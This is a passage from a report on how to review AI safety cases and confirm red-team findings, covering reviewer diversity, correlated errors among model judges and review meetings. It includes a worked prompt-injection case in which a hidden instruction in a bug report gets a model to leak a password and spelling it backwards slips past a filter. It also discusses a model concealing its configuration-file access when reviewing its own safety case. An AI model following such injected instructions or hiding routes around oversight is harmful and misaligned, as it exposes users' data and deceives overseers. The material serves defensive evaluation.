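| Operations engineer from outside the model's team | Five | Lists everything the model can change and checks the limits on each | Direct access to the live systems |
| Second evaluation specialist, from another organisation | Five | Reruns a sample of the tests with her own scoring rule | The test setup and raw logs |

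The team of two has a good chance of finding both flaws in the invented case because the evaluation specialist has the test logs and the safety engineer has the permission records.

A team of two has no specialist in outages or operations, so the safety engineer has to learn about them from interviews. The team of five has an operations engineer, but she is an insider and may be reluctant to criticise colleagues. She is there for her knowledge of the systems, and the developer shouldn't rely on her alone to decide whether the argument is good enough.

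For a claim about biological weapons, a biologist would replace the outage specialist. The biologist should probably be one of the first two reviewers, because a safety engineer can't learn enough biology from an interview to judge which results are dangerous.

The reasons for these choices vary a good deal in strength:

| Choice | Basis |
|---|---|
| Use different methods, even with two reviewers | Evidence from software, including the work of Li and colleagues and Biffl and Halling |
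| Have one reviewer build a model to look for omissions | Some evidence from Li and colleagues, who gave reviewers a second document for comparison |
| Add a specialist in the hazard | Evidence that subject knowledge helps individuals find more; judgement that she would find different flaws |
| Include all four fields | Judgement, since nobody has compared such teams on safety cases |
| Give reviewers different people to interview | Judgement |
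| Repeat the evidence check in a team of five | Theory favours spreading effort over methods; judgement about which one to repeat |

The team that reviewed DeepMind's safety case also combined several fields, but it had no comparison group that could show whether the combination helped.

Reviewers should practise an unfamiliar method before using it on the real document. The Ohio State students improved over their first three rounds with each technique before levelling off. A developer could give reviewers two or three old safety cases with known flaws to practise on. The developer could also see from the results which reviewers miss the same flaws, which is better evidence for choosing a team than their professions.

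## AI models as additional reviewers

A language model can read a safety case in minutes, and a developer could buy many such reviews for the price of one human reviewer. Replacing a few human reviewers with many models would work only if models find real flaws and additional models find flaws the earlier ones missed. A few studies have tested models on safety arguments directly, but most of the evidence on how much different models' answers overlap comes from simpler tasks, such as exam questions.

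### Asking a model for defeaters

The idea of using AI models as additional reviewers came from engineers who wrote assurance cases using eliminative argumentation. In this method, the diagram includes defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong, and confidence grows as the developer answers them. People can overlook defeaters, so *Supporting Assurance Case Development Using Generative AI* proposed having a model suggest more. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) was an early attempt at this.

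In the invented safety case, the developer would give the model the claims, the argument and the evidence, and ask for reasons to doubt them. For each reason the model must state what the flaw is, where in the argument it lies, and why it matters. A good answer might be:

- What: the coding model may be able to affect live services without writing code.
- Where: the step from "engineers catch harmful code" to the top claim.
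- Why: if it can, reading all the code will not prevent a severe incident.

The reviewing model has no information about the configuration files if the safety case never mentions them. It can only suggest that some other route may exist, and an engineer then has to check.

### What 171 defeaters were worth

Viger, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, collected 171 defeaters that GPT-4 had written for nine fragments of two industrial assurance cases. One case covered a car's adaptive cruise control, and the other the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from damage. Some prompts supplied background information, some asked for generic doubts and some asked for challenges specific to the context.

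In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2025) went back to the scores two experts had given these defeaters. The experts scored the what, the where and the why separately, giving 0 for absent or unusable, 1 for generic, and 2 for specific and reasonable. One defeater for the CERN case was that the argument relied totally on one monitoring system to detect dangerous beam loss. It got 2 for both what and where because it named the system and the claim, but 1 for why because it included little beyond the possibility that the monitor might fail.

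The two experts often disagreed. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, so that 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement:

| Part of the defeater | Cruise control | CERN |
|---|---|---|
| What | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Where | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Why | −0.02 | 0.15 |

The two experts gave the same score for the rationale behind the cruise control defeaters 56% of the time. But both mostly gave 2s, so they would have matched about 57% of the time by chance.

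Rohlinger and colleagues then trained programs to predict the experts' scores. BERT, an older language model, turned the text of each defeater into a list of numbers, which a classifier used to predict the score. Some versions also used the defeater's place in the argument. The researchers trained the classifiers mostly on defeaters the experts had agreed on and tested them on defeaters the experts had disagreed on. Their preferred version achieved an average F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, of about 0.84 out of 1.

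This figure makes the program look much better than it is. It appears to count a prediction as right if it matches either expert, so when two experts disagree on a three-point scale, two of the three possible answers count as right. Against one expert at a time, F1 was between 0.43 and 0.69. The program also gave a 2 in 169 of its 184 predictions for "what" and "why". On the CERN defeaters, the simplest classifier's results are the same as answering 2 every time would give. None of the more elaborate classifiers had a higher F1 than this when a match with either expert counted as right, though several did better against a single expert.

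Rohlinger and colleagues also report that the program agreed with each expert more than the experts agreed with each other. But they had chosen the test defeaters because the experts disagreed about them, so almost any program would have got this result. A developer who generates hundreds of defeaters still needs people to sort them.

Even a perfect score would show only that a defeater is specific and reasonable, and the developer may already have dealt with it. The developers of the two assurance cases confirmed 25% of the defeaters as reasonable doubts or errors, which is a more useful result. That rate is respectable, since only 13% of the problems the Lucent code reviewers wrote down were true defects, though "reasonable doubt" is an easier standard to meet. Checking 171 defeaters at 15 minutes each would take about 43 hours, or roughly an hour for each one confirmed.

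*AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025), a talk on the same project, adds that only about 5% of the defeaters were hopelessly irrelevant or incoherent, and about 52% were concrete in all three parts. In a trial described in the talk, eight practitioners used the tool while developing assurance cases. They adopted about 32% of the model's defeaters and found the tool especially useful as a check after their own first pass. People alone identified about 23% of the defeaters and the model alone about 30%. If these are shares of one combined list, the people found about 70% of it, and the model made their list about 43% longer.

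This is the best evidence that a model can complement human reviewers of a safety argument, but the trial was small, and a defeater that someone adopts isn't necessarily a real flaw.

*LLMs as Judges* is less encouraging. It tested four models as reviewers of assurance cases from healthcare, cars and computing, using prompts built from formal review rules. DeepSeek-R1 did best, but the models sometimes invented problems or wrote comments too generic to help. All the models in these studies are now old, and newer ones may well do better.

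In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) investigated whether scientific evidence supported these uses. According to Rohlinger and colleagues, Graydon objects that research on these uses has redefined defeaters as hazards or failure conditions, which differ from flaws in reasoning, and that a generic search for them may not replace a safety analysis. For example, a model can easily write that a sensor might fail, but it is harder to work out whether a particular argument would still hold if the sensor did fail.

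### How often models make the same mistakes

Several models from different companies might seem to solve the problem of shared misses. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on two large sets of multiple-choice answers. They took every pair of models, looked at the questions that both got wrong, and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer:

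| Source of the answers | Models | Same wrong answer | If models chose wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Two people who had never met would also exceed the random rate, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. It is more worrying that the overlap was larger between models from the same company, and between accurate models even from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. A developer can't always tell from the names whether two models are related.

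Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two very accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right. Their measure, called CAPA, therefore compares the agreement they observed with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

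CAPA also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of this trend.

Both studies used multiple-choice questions, where a model can't raise a concern that isn't already listed. Models might overlap less when they search a document freely, or they might overlap more if they all start with the same obvious concerns.

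### Nine judges with two votes

Developers often use a panel of models as judges and average their scores. There is a simple formula for how much independent information such a panel contains. Suppose n judges each give a score whose error has variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation r. The variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With k independent judges it would be σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

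k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If nine judges have an error correlation (r) of 0.5, their average carries as much information as the average of 9/5 = 1.8 independent judges. Adding eleven more judges of the same kind raises this only to 1.9, and no number of them can raise it above 1/r, which is 2.

Two studies from 2026 measured r for real panels. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had said. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two responses to a prompt, and included some of this year's strongest models:

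| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli's nine models | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open-weight models, each with two prompts | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six frontier models and five open-weight ones | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The whole panel got 72.0% right, and the best single model 71.8%. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Some of the 9.1% may reflect sentences that people found ambiguous, but the effective number of independent models was also about 2 on a different task with clearer answers.

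Kohli estimated that groups of ten people had an effective number between 4.0 and 5.8 on three such sets of sentences, about twice that of the models. This estimate is rougher than the figure for the models because it comes from random draws from the pooled human answers. It suggests that a developer who already has several model judges would gain more from adding a person than from adding another model.

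Using frontier models from different providers did little to make the judges more independent. In Hossain and colleagues' data, the average correlation between frontier models from different providers was 0.42, compared with 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models. The correlation between frontier and open-weight models was much lower, at 0.07. However, a majority vote of the three strongest models was right 93.3% of the time on the main test, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel of eleven. A panel can therefore have more independent information by this measure and still vote less accurately, because the extra judges are worse.

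### Why the effective number doesn't measure coverage

The effective number describes how noisy an average is. It doesn't give the share of flaws that at least one reviewer finds. Suppose nine models each miss half the flaws in a safety case, and their misses have a correlation of 0.5. At least two quite different situations fit this description:

- For half the flaws, the models act as one, so either all nine find the flaw or all nine miss it, with equal probability. They find the other flaws independently. Together they cover about 75% of all flaws.
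- Half the flaws are hard, and each model misses them 85% of the time. The rest are easy, and each model misses them 15% of the time. The nine work independently on any given flaw and together cover about 88%.

The effective number is 1.8 in both cases. Treating 1.8 as a number of independent reviewers in the basic coverage formula gives 71%, which is wrong for both.

A weak model that makes a vote less accurate can still be a good extra reviewer, because it can find a real flaw to add to a combined list of concerns.

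### Can many models replace a few people?

Models have several advantages as reviewers. A single model has some knowledge of cloud outages, software testing and virology, fields that would otherwise need several specialists. It also doesn't get tired, which matters when safety cases are long. *LLMs as Judges* notes that the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and cite nearly 400 other documents. The developer can also repeat the same review after every revision, although the results may change when the provider updates the model.

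Models are also unusually easy to measure because they can be run repeatedly on the same case. A developer can plant 50 flaws in old safety cases, run each model on them 100 times and estimate how likely it is to miss each flaw. Applying the theory of shared misses requires these estimates, which almost nobody can afford to collect from human experts.

Training on much of the same text probably gives AI reviewers similar gaps in knowledge, and several models given only the developer's document have no more information than one does. Giving them the permission records would help far more than doubling their number. A developer could also let a model search the live systems for everything the coding model can change, though giving another AI that access creates its own risk.

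Empty concerns are the other problem. Viger argues that when a model invents a defeater, the false doubt makes engineers too cautious, which is safer than false confidence. That is true of a single defeater, but if fifty model reviews each raise 20 concerns, the developer has 1,000 to answer. Even if half are duplicates, checking the rest for 15 minutes each takes 125 hours, about three weeks' work for a human reviewer. A tired engineer may dismiss the concern about configuration files along with the others, and a developer that has answered 500 concerns may feel much safer than it should.

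Researchers could easily compare models with people on a real AI safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* lists 20 defeaters, so researchers could give several models DeepMind's paper and count how many of the 20 each model identifies. They would need models trained before the review came out, since later models' training data may include it. A model that identified 15 would be worth including in any review, but the five it missed might include the most important.

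For now, the evidence favours using models in addition to human reviewers to find more concerns. The human reviewers should still write their own lists first. After that, running two or three models that differ in capability and in the records they are given is probably more useful than running the best model fifty times.

### When a model reviews its own safety case

A developer might ask the coding model to review the argument for its own safety, or ask the model's successor, which the same company trained on much of the same data. This creates two separate problems.

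An AI reviewer is likely to share the blind spots of the model under review. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers and found that the graders gave too much credit to models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. A grader that would have given the same wrong answer marks it as right, so this can happen without any favoritism.

Goel and colleagues found the same favouritism with nine judges and 39 models. The correlation between a judge's scores and its similarity to the model it was marking averaged 0.84. Some of that arose because accurate models resemble each other, but after controlling for accuracy the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model right on 71% of questions and a Llama model right on 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice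 version of the test. These are correlations on exam questions, so they don't prove that similarity causes the favouritism or that it would be as strong in a safety review.

The other problem is that the model may have a motive to hide flaws, which matters when the safety case has to rule out that the model is working against its developer. An honest model may not think of the configuration files, and a model that hopes to use them will leave them out, so either can produce a review with no serious concerns. A clean review is therefore reassuring only if the developer already believes the model is honest, which is part of what the safety case was meant to establish. When a flaw exists, a clean review is more likely to come from a dishonest model, because an honest one might have reported the flaw.

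An engineer can check the concerns a model raises about itself without trusting the model. If it reports that it can edit configuration files, for example, the engineer can look at its permissions. The developer should therefore investigate these reports but give almost no weight to the model's approval. A hostile model could still raise dozens of plausible concerns to distract engineers from the real problem.

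Using another company's model makes a shared motive less likely, but Hossain and colleagues' figures suggest it may do little to reduce shared blind spots. An older, weaker model probably has more distinctive blind spots, but it may be unable to follow a subtle argument. A developer could reasonably use both and still make a person responsible for deciding whether the model's safety case is good enough.

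## Confirming red-team findings and combining reviews

Whoever decides whether a model is safe enough to use will probably start with a pile of concerns from people and models, some of them wrong and many of them repeated. Three questions then need answers, and they call for different numbers of reviewers:

| Question | What it takes | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Have testers found the failures that exist? | People who search in different ways | As many as keep finding serious new failures |
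| Is a reported failure real? | The exact attack, the same setup and enough attempts | One person other than the tester, and another if they disagree |
| How serious is it? | Facts about the system, and judgement | Two people who rate it separately, and a third if they differ |

No study seems to have tested the numbers in the last two rows, so they are a judgement. But a crowd is clearly more useful for the first question than for the second, because one person can show that an attack works by repeating it successfully.

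### One finding, from report to repair

The tester who hid an instruction in a bug report got the invented company's model to post a password on a public web page. Suppose she writes that the attack worked in 6 of 200 attempts. Ben, who had no part in her test, repeats the attack 100 times with the same setup, and it works once.

That one success confirms the failure. Ben's 1% doesn't show that she exaggerated, because if the true rate is 3%, he would see one success or none about 19% of the time. Together they have 7 successes in 300 attempts, or 2.3%.

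Ana and Ben then rate the severity separately. Ana calls the finding minor, because the attack nearly always fails and she thinks the password opens a test account. Ben calls it critical, because he thinks the password opens customer records. An engineer looks up the account and finds that Ben is right about the password. The low success rate isn't very reassuring either, since an attacker who can file 200 bug reports has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Ana and Ben may still disagree about whether staff would notice 200 strange bug reports, which is a matter of judgement.

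To find the cause, Ben changes the test and runs each new version 300 times:

| Version of the test | Successes in 300 attempts |
|---|---|
| Original attack | 7 |
| Same instruction in an email | 8 |
| Password filter on, as in normal use | 0 |
| Filter on, and the instruction asks for the password backwards | 6 |
| Filter off, and no permission to post publicly | 0 |

The email result suggests that the model follows instructions wherever it reads them, so screening bug reports would fix little. The next row shows that the tester had left the filter off, but the live system is also exposed because the filter only detects a password written forwards. A developer that stopped at that row might wrongly dismiss the finding as a fault in the test. Removing the permission to post is probably the quickest repair, but the model would still follow the hidden instruction and might leak the password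 some other way.

One careful person did nearly all of this work. A second person helped with the severity rating and might also have helped by thinking of the backwards password, which was a new search.

An outside tester may not know where to send such a report. At a workshop in October 2024, Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said that professional penetration testers have rules about whom to tell and when, but that he disclosed AI flaws ad hoc, for example by writing a paper and posting it online. The Freedom to Tinker blog's report on the workshop also describes a proposal by Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face for "coordinated flaw disclosures", which would include automated verification of reported flaws and a process for adjudicating them.

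### Keeping every concern or taking a vote

When several reviewers examine the same safety case, the developer has to decide which of their concerns to keep. Suppose three reviewers work independently, and each has a 35% chance of spotting any given flaw (about what one student team had with the railway document) and a 10% chance of raising any given false concern.

If the developer keeps every concern, it loses a real flaw only when all three reviewers miss it, so it catches 1 − 0.65³, or 72.5%. If it keeps only concerns that a majority raised, it catches a flaw when exactly two reviewers or all three find it:

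3 × 0.35² × 0.65 + 0.35³ = 28.2%

The same calculation with 10% in place of 35% gives the false concerns:

| Rule | Real flaws kept | False concerns kept |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 35% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 72.5% | 27.1% |
| At least two of three | 28.2% | 2.8% |
| All three | 4.3% | 0.1% |

A developer that hires three reviewers and requires a majority to agree on each flaw catches fewer real flaws than one of those reviewers would alone. Adding more reviewers under the same rule lowers the share caught further, to 24% with five and 17% with nine.

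Majority voting works well when each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. Here each reviewer fails to mention a real flaw 65% of the time, usually because she never thought of it. Counting her silence as a vote against the concern treats her as if she had considered and rejected it.

The majority rule does remove nearly all the false concerns, and a developer can get that benefit in a better way by making search and confirmation separate steps. Suppose a safety case has 20 real flaws, and there are 40 false concerns that a reviewer might raise. The developer keeps every concern, then asks someone to check each one against the evidence. Suppose the checker accepts 90% of the real flaws and 10% of the false concerns:

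| Procedure | Real flaws kept | False concerns kept |
|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| Keep everything | 14.5 | 10.8 |
| Keep everything, then check each concern | 13.1 | 1.1 |

Checking the concerns identifies more than twice as many real flaws as a vote does, with no more false concerns. The developer would have to check about 25 concerns, which would take roughly three days at an hour each.

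The checker's 90% is an assumption. It is plausible for a concern like "12 of the 200 catches were not catches", because the checker can open the log, but less so for "the model may have some other route to the live services", which a checker who doesn't know those services could easily dismiss. Even so, the checker would have to reject more than 60% of the real flaws for the developer to do worse than with a majority vote.

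Real reviewers also miss some of the same flaws, which narrows the gap between the two rules. If no reviewer can see 22% of the flaws, as in one of the curves fitted to the railway results, three reviewers catch 65% of all flaws when the developer keeps every flaw that any of them reports, and 33% when it keeps only those that at least two report. The two rules would give the same result only if all three reviewers always found the same flaws.

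Voting makes more sense once all reviewers have seen the same evidence and answered the same question, such as how severe a confirmed failure is. Even then, the votes may provide much less information than the same number of independent votes would, as with the panels of model judges.

### Raters who disagree

People have disagreed about red-team results since the first large collections of them. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic collected nearly 39,000 attacks by paid members of the public. Other people who reread a sample of the conversations often disagreed about which attacks had succeeded.

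In STAR, a red-teaming method developed by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024), two people rated each conversation, and a third arbitrated when their ratings were far apart. For attacks on a particular demographic group, the researchers also used raters from that group, who tended to be more sensitive to the harm, a difference that averaging everyone's scores would have hidden.

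More recent raters still disagree. The three reviewers of *SkillSafetyBench* chose the same action for only 60% of the test cases. Developers now leave much of the marking to AI models, which can mark thousands of conversations but can also make the same mistake in all of them.

In 2025, OpenAI tested how well its own models and Anthropic's resisted jailbreaks. It used 60 forbidden questions with roughly 20 variations of each, and an automatic grader scored the answers. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. After people read a large selection of the apparent failures, OpenAI concluded that grader errors caused most of the gap.

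In one test, a landlord wanted a professional way to avoid renting to families, old people and disabled people. Sonnet 4 refused bluntly, which the grader marked as a success. Opus 4 told the landlord to apply lawful criteria, such as credit scores and rental history, equally to everyone, which the grader marked as a failure. OpenAI calls the failing mark an error, which seems right, although a stricter rater might say that Opus 4 should have objected to the landlord's aim.

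The errors OpenAI describes are safe answers that the grader marked as failures. Harmful answers marked as safe would matter more, and a reviewer can find them only by also reading a sample of the answers the grader marked as safe.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

It is much harder to tell whether testers have found the failures that exist, unless someone already knows what those failures are. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) set up a test with a known answer by training a model to pursue a hidden objective. The objective was to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. For example, the model had learned that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong.

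Four teams who didn't know about the objective had three days to investigate the model, and three of them discovered the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, so they could study its internal computations and search the documents that had taught it about reward models. The fourth team could only send the model questions and read its answers, and it didn't discover the objective.

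This fits the earlier argument about permission records, since the fourth team would probably have gained more from the training data than from a few extra members. But only one team had restricted access, and it may have been unlucky or used poorer methods. The teams also presumably expected to find something. An auditor of an ordinary model doesn't know whether there is a hidden objective, so she has to decide when to stop looking and may convince herself that she has found one when none exists.

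### What two companies found in each other's models

OpenAI's jailbreak test was part of its 2025 exchange of safety tests with Anthropic. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models and, for comparison, its own Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. It relied mainly on a Claude-based agent that held more than a thousand long conversations with each model in invented situations. Another copy of Claude scored the results.

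Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with clearly harmful requests, but o3 did as well as the Claude models or better on most of these tests. Anthropic then tried a second agent, which chose its own lines of attack and favoured many short conversations, and o3 no longer looked better than the Claude models.

Two methods from the same company therefore gave different results for the same model, and it isn't clear which is right. Scores from the first agent depended heavily on a list of 250 starting prompts, which Anthropic calls fairly arbitrary. A developer that used only the first agent would have been too confident about o3, and hiring more people to run that agent would not have helped.

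Anthropic also made OpenAI's models use tools through ordinary text instead of the mechanism OpenAI provides. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6% of conversations, and Anthropic thinks its setup almost certainly caused them. An outsider is especially likely to create this kind of false failure, so someone who knows the model well should help confirm the results. The companies did exchange their findings before publication to avoid major misunderstandings.

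In some of its tests, OpenAI took attacks that people had found by probing its own models and replayed them word for word against Claude. A replay is a good way to confirm a known failure but a poor way to search for a different model's weaknesses. OpenAI points out that the other models may have vulnerabilities that these tests miss.

It is unclear how much either company learned from the exchange. OpenAI says that Anthropic's findings generally matched its existing research priorities, and that it had already seen similar results for its reasoning models. It gives Anthropic more credit for novelty in its tests of unusual areas, such as whether a model would report wrongdoing to outsiders. A company has a reason to say that it already knew about its problems, and OpenAI's account doesn't list which failures were new to it. Such a list would be the best evidence of whether the exchange was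 worth repeating.

Anthropic says it is uncertain about both the precision of its tests (the share of reported failures that are real) and their recall, or coverage (the share of real failures that the tests find). Without an estimate of recall, nobody can say how many more testers the two companies would need.

### New searchers and repeated discoveries

Software companies have much longer records of many people searching the same product. In a bug bounty programme, a company pays outsiders who report security flaws. In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) analysed 25,358 valid reports about Chromium, the code behind Google's Chrome browser, and 6,066 about Firefox. The reports came from the companies' own staff and tools as well as from outsiders. About 15% of the Chromium reports and 21% of the Firefox reports described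 a flaw that someone had already reported.

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) calculated vulnerability rediscovery rates of 12.7% for their whole dataset, 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure.

These figures show that most reports describe something new, even after thousands of earlier ones. But they understate how much searchers overlap, because once a company fixes a flaw, nobody else can find it. Chromium's developers took about 12 days on average to fix flaws in development versions, and searchers rediscovered 4% of those flaws. Flaws in the stable version, which most people use, took 81 days on average to fix, and searchers rediscovered 9% of them. The stable version also attracted over six times as many outside reporters, so the longer fix time was not the only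 reason for its higher rediscovery rate.

Atefi and colleagues also found that rediscoveries were most common soon after the first report, then tapered off over a long period. They conclude that only a limited number of flaws are quick to find, and that others may stay hidden for a long time. Separate reviewers missed the same flaws because of this uneven difficulty.

New people seem to help more than extra effort by the same people. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow* (2016) examined 35 bounty programmes on HackerOne. Each searcher found only a limited number of flaws in a programme, but the total grew with the number of searchers, so the study recommends that companies recruit new ones. A newcomer may bring a new method as well as being an additional searcher, and the bounty data don't distinguish between these two effects.

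Insiders and outsiders also reported different types of flaw in both browsers. In Chromium, insiders most often reported errors in the bounds of a memory buffer, while outsiders most often reported code that used memory after the program had released it. This supports using both groups, but with more than 12,000 Chromium reports from each, even a small difference would have been statistically significant.

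Neither group necessarily looks for flaws where attackers do. Atefi and colleagues identified 18 Firefox vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited. Outside reporters rarely covered the component that these vulnerabilities affected most often. Eighteen cases are too few to establish a pattern, but a developer could reasonably assign some of its red team to the kinds of attack that have caused real incidents.

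Repeated reports of a flaw can help rate its severity. Bounty programmes usually pay nothing for a duplicate, which makes sense if the company only wants new flaws. But Atefi and colleagues argue that the value of a report depends partly on how likely an attacker was to find the flaw first. If three testers separately find the same attack on an AI model within a week, an attacker can probably find it too. The developer should therefore record the repeats and treat the failure as more urgent.

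### Do meetings add findings or lose them?

Once several reviewers have written their lists, they usually meet. Lawrence Votta studied 20 design inspections at AT&T and found that only about 5% of the faults first came up in the meeting. In the code inspections that Porter and colleagues studied, about a third did, and the share reached 80% in some meetings.

McCarthy, Porter and colleagues, in *An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives*, looked for an explanation. AT&T developers told them that some reviewers searched for faults before the meeting and used it to tell the author what they had found. Others read the code beforehand only to become familiar with it and searched for faults during the meeting, so they would naturally find more there.

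The researchers also checked their notes, which covered 40% of the code inspections. Only 30% of the faults first found in a meeting came from a visible group discussion. People may have found many of the others simply because they were looking at the code a second time.

If so, reviewers might do just as well by taking that second look alone. McCarthy and colleagues tested this in 1995 with 21 graduate students in teams of three. Each team had two sessions of up to two and a half hours to inspect a software specification:

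| First session, alone | Second session | Faults found |
|---|---|---|
| Read to prepare, without taking notes | Meet and search together | 19% |
| Search for faults | Meet, combine findings and search further | 23% |
| Search for faults | Search again alone | 46% |

The teams that never met found about twice as many faults. The experiment covered only 13 inspections, and banning notes probably held back the first group. But Adam Porter reports, in a summary of his research at the University of Maryland, that he also ran the experiment with 27 professional developers. Reviews without meetings again found more faults, only because people found more new faults working alone in a second session than in a meeting.

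Other work supports this. Porter and Johnson (1997), in *Assessing software review meetings*, reanalysed two experiments they had carried out independently and found strikingly similar results. Porter's summary also mentions an industrial study of about 3,000 inspections, in which those without meetings did as well as those with them. It is therefore fairly safe to say that reviewers don't need a meeting to find flaws, but much less certain that they find twice as many without one.

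Meetings can also lose findings. In the 1995 experiment, teams that had searched beforehand lost only about 5% of faults this way. Bianchi, Lanubile and Visaggio (2001), in *A controlled experiment to assess the effectiveness of inspection meetings*, had more than 100 undergraduates inspect requirements documents and found that meetings lost more defects than they added. Most of the lost defects were ones that only one team member had found, so a meeting can work like an informal majority vote.

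Porter finds that meetings suppress false alarms and help groups make decisions. Both benefits help with confirming findings, so the best time to meet is after everyone has searched alone, preferably twice. The group can then discuss which concerns are real and how serious they are, with everyone's original list still on record.

### Recording concerns and who must answer them

A concern can survive the meeting and still disappear, as several early doubts did in the review of DeepMind's safety case. A shared register makes this less likely. For the invented company, part of it might look like this:

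| Concern | Raised by | Owner | Answer so far | Dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of the 200 catches were not catches | Ben | Test engineer | Confirmed; figure corrected to 188 | None |
| The model can edit configuration files that nobody reads | Ana | Operations engineer | Confirmed; company must limit edits before release | None |
| Hidden instructions can make the model leak passwords | Tester | Security engineer | Public posting removed; deeper cause still open | Ben expects the model to leak through other channels |
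| Engineers may approve code carelessly at night | AI reviewer | Safety lead | Rejected; no night approvals in the records | Ana notes that the records cover only 90 days |

Each concern has one owner, who must get an answer but shouldn't decide alone whether it is good enough. Otherwise the test engineer could close a concern about her own test. Whoever raised the concern should see the answer and be able to object.

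Dissent should stay in the register under the dissenter's name, with her reason and the evidence that would change her mind. For example, a reviewer might write that a year of approval records would satisfy her. The developer then knows what evidence to provide, and later reviewers don't have to rediscover the objection. If the register records only that "the team agreed", outsiders can't tell whether one reviewer had serious doubts.

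Developers, too, can record the recommendations they refuse. When outside assessors recommended changes to the tests of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI published which ones it had adopted and why it had not adopted the others, which lets readers judge its reasons.

A register doesn't stop reviewers from relying on each other. Suppose Ana and Ben each have a 60% chance of catching a flaw when they work as carefully as they would alone. Together they would catch 84% of such flaws. If each relaxes because the other is also looking, and each one's chance falls to 35%, together they would catch only 58%, slightly less than one careful reviewer would.

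One way to prevent this is to have each reviewer, before she sees anyone else's findings, write down what she opened, what she reran and what she took on trust. Similarly, the person confirming a red-team finding should work from the raw attack, not the tester's summary. If Ana and Ben both list the test log under "took on trust", the developer can see that nobody has opened it and can still ask one of them to look.
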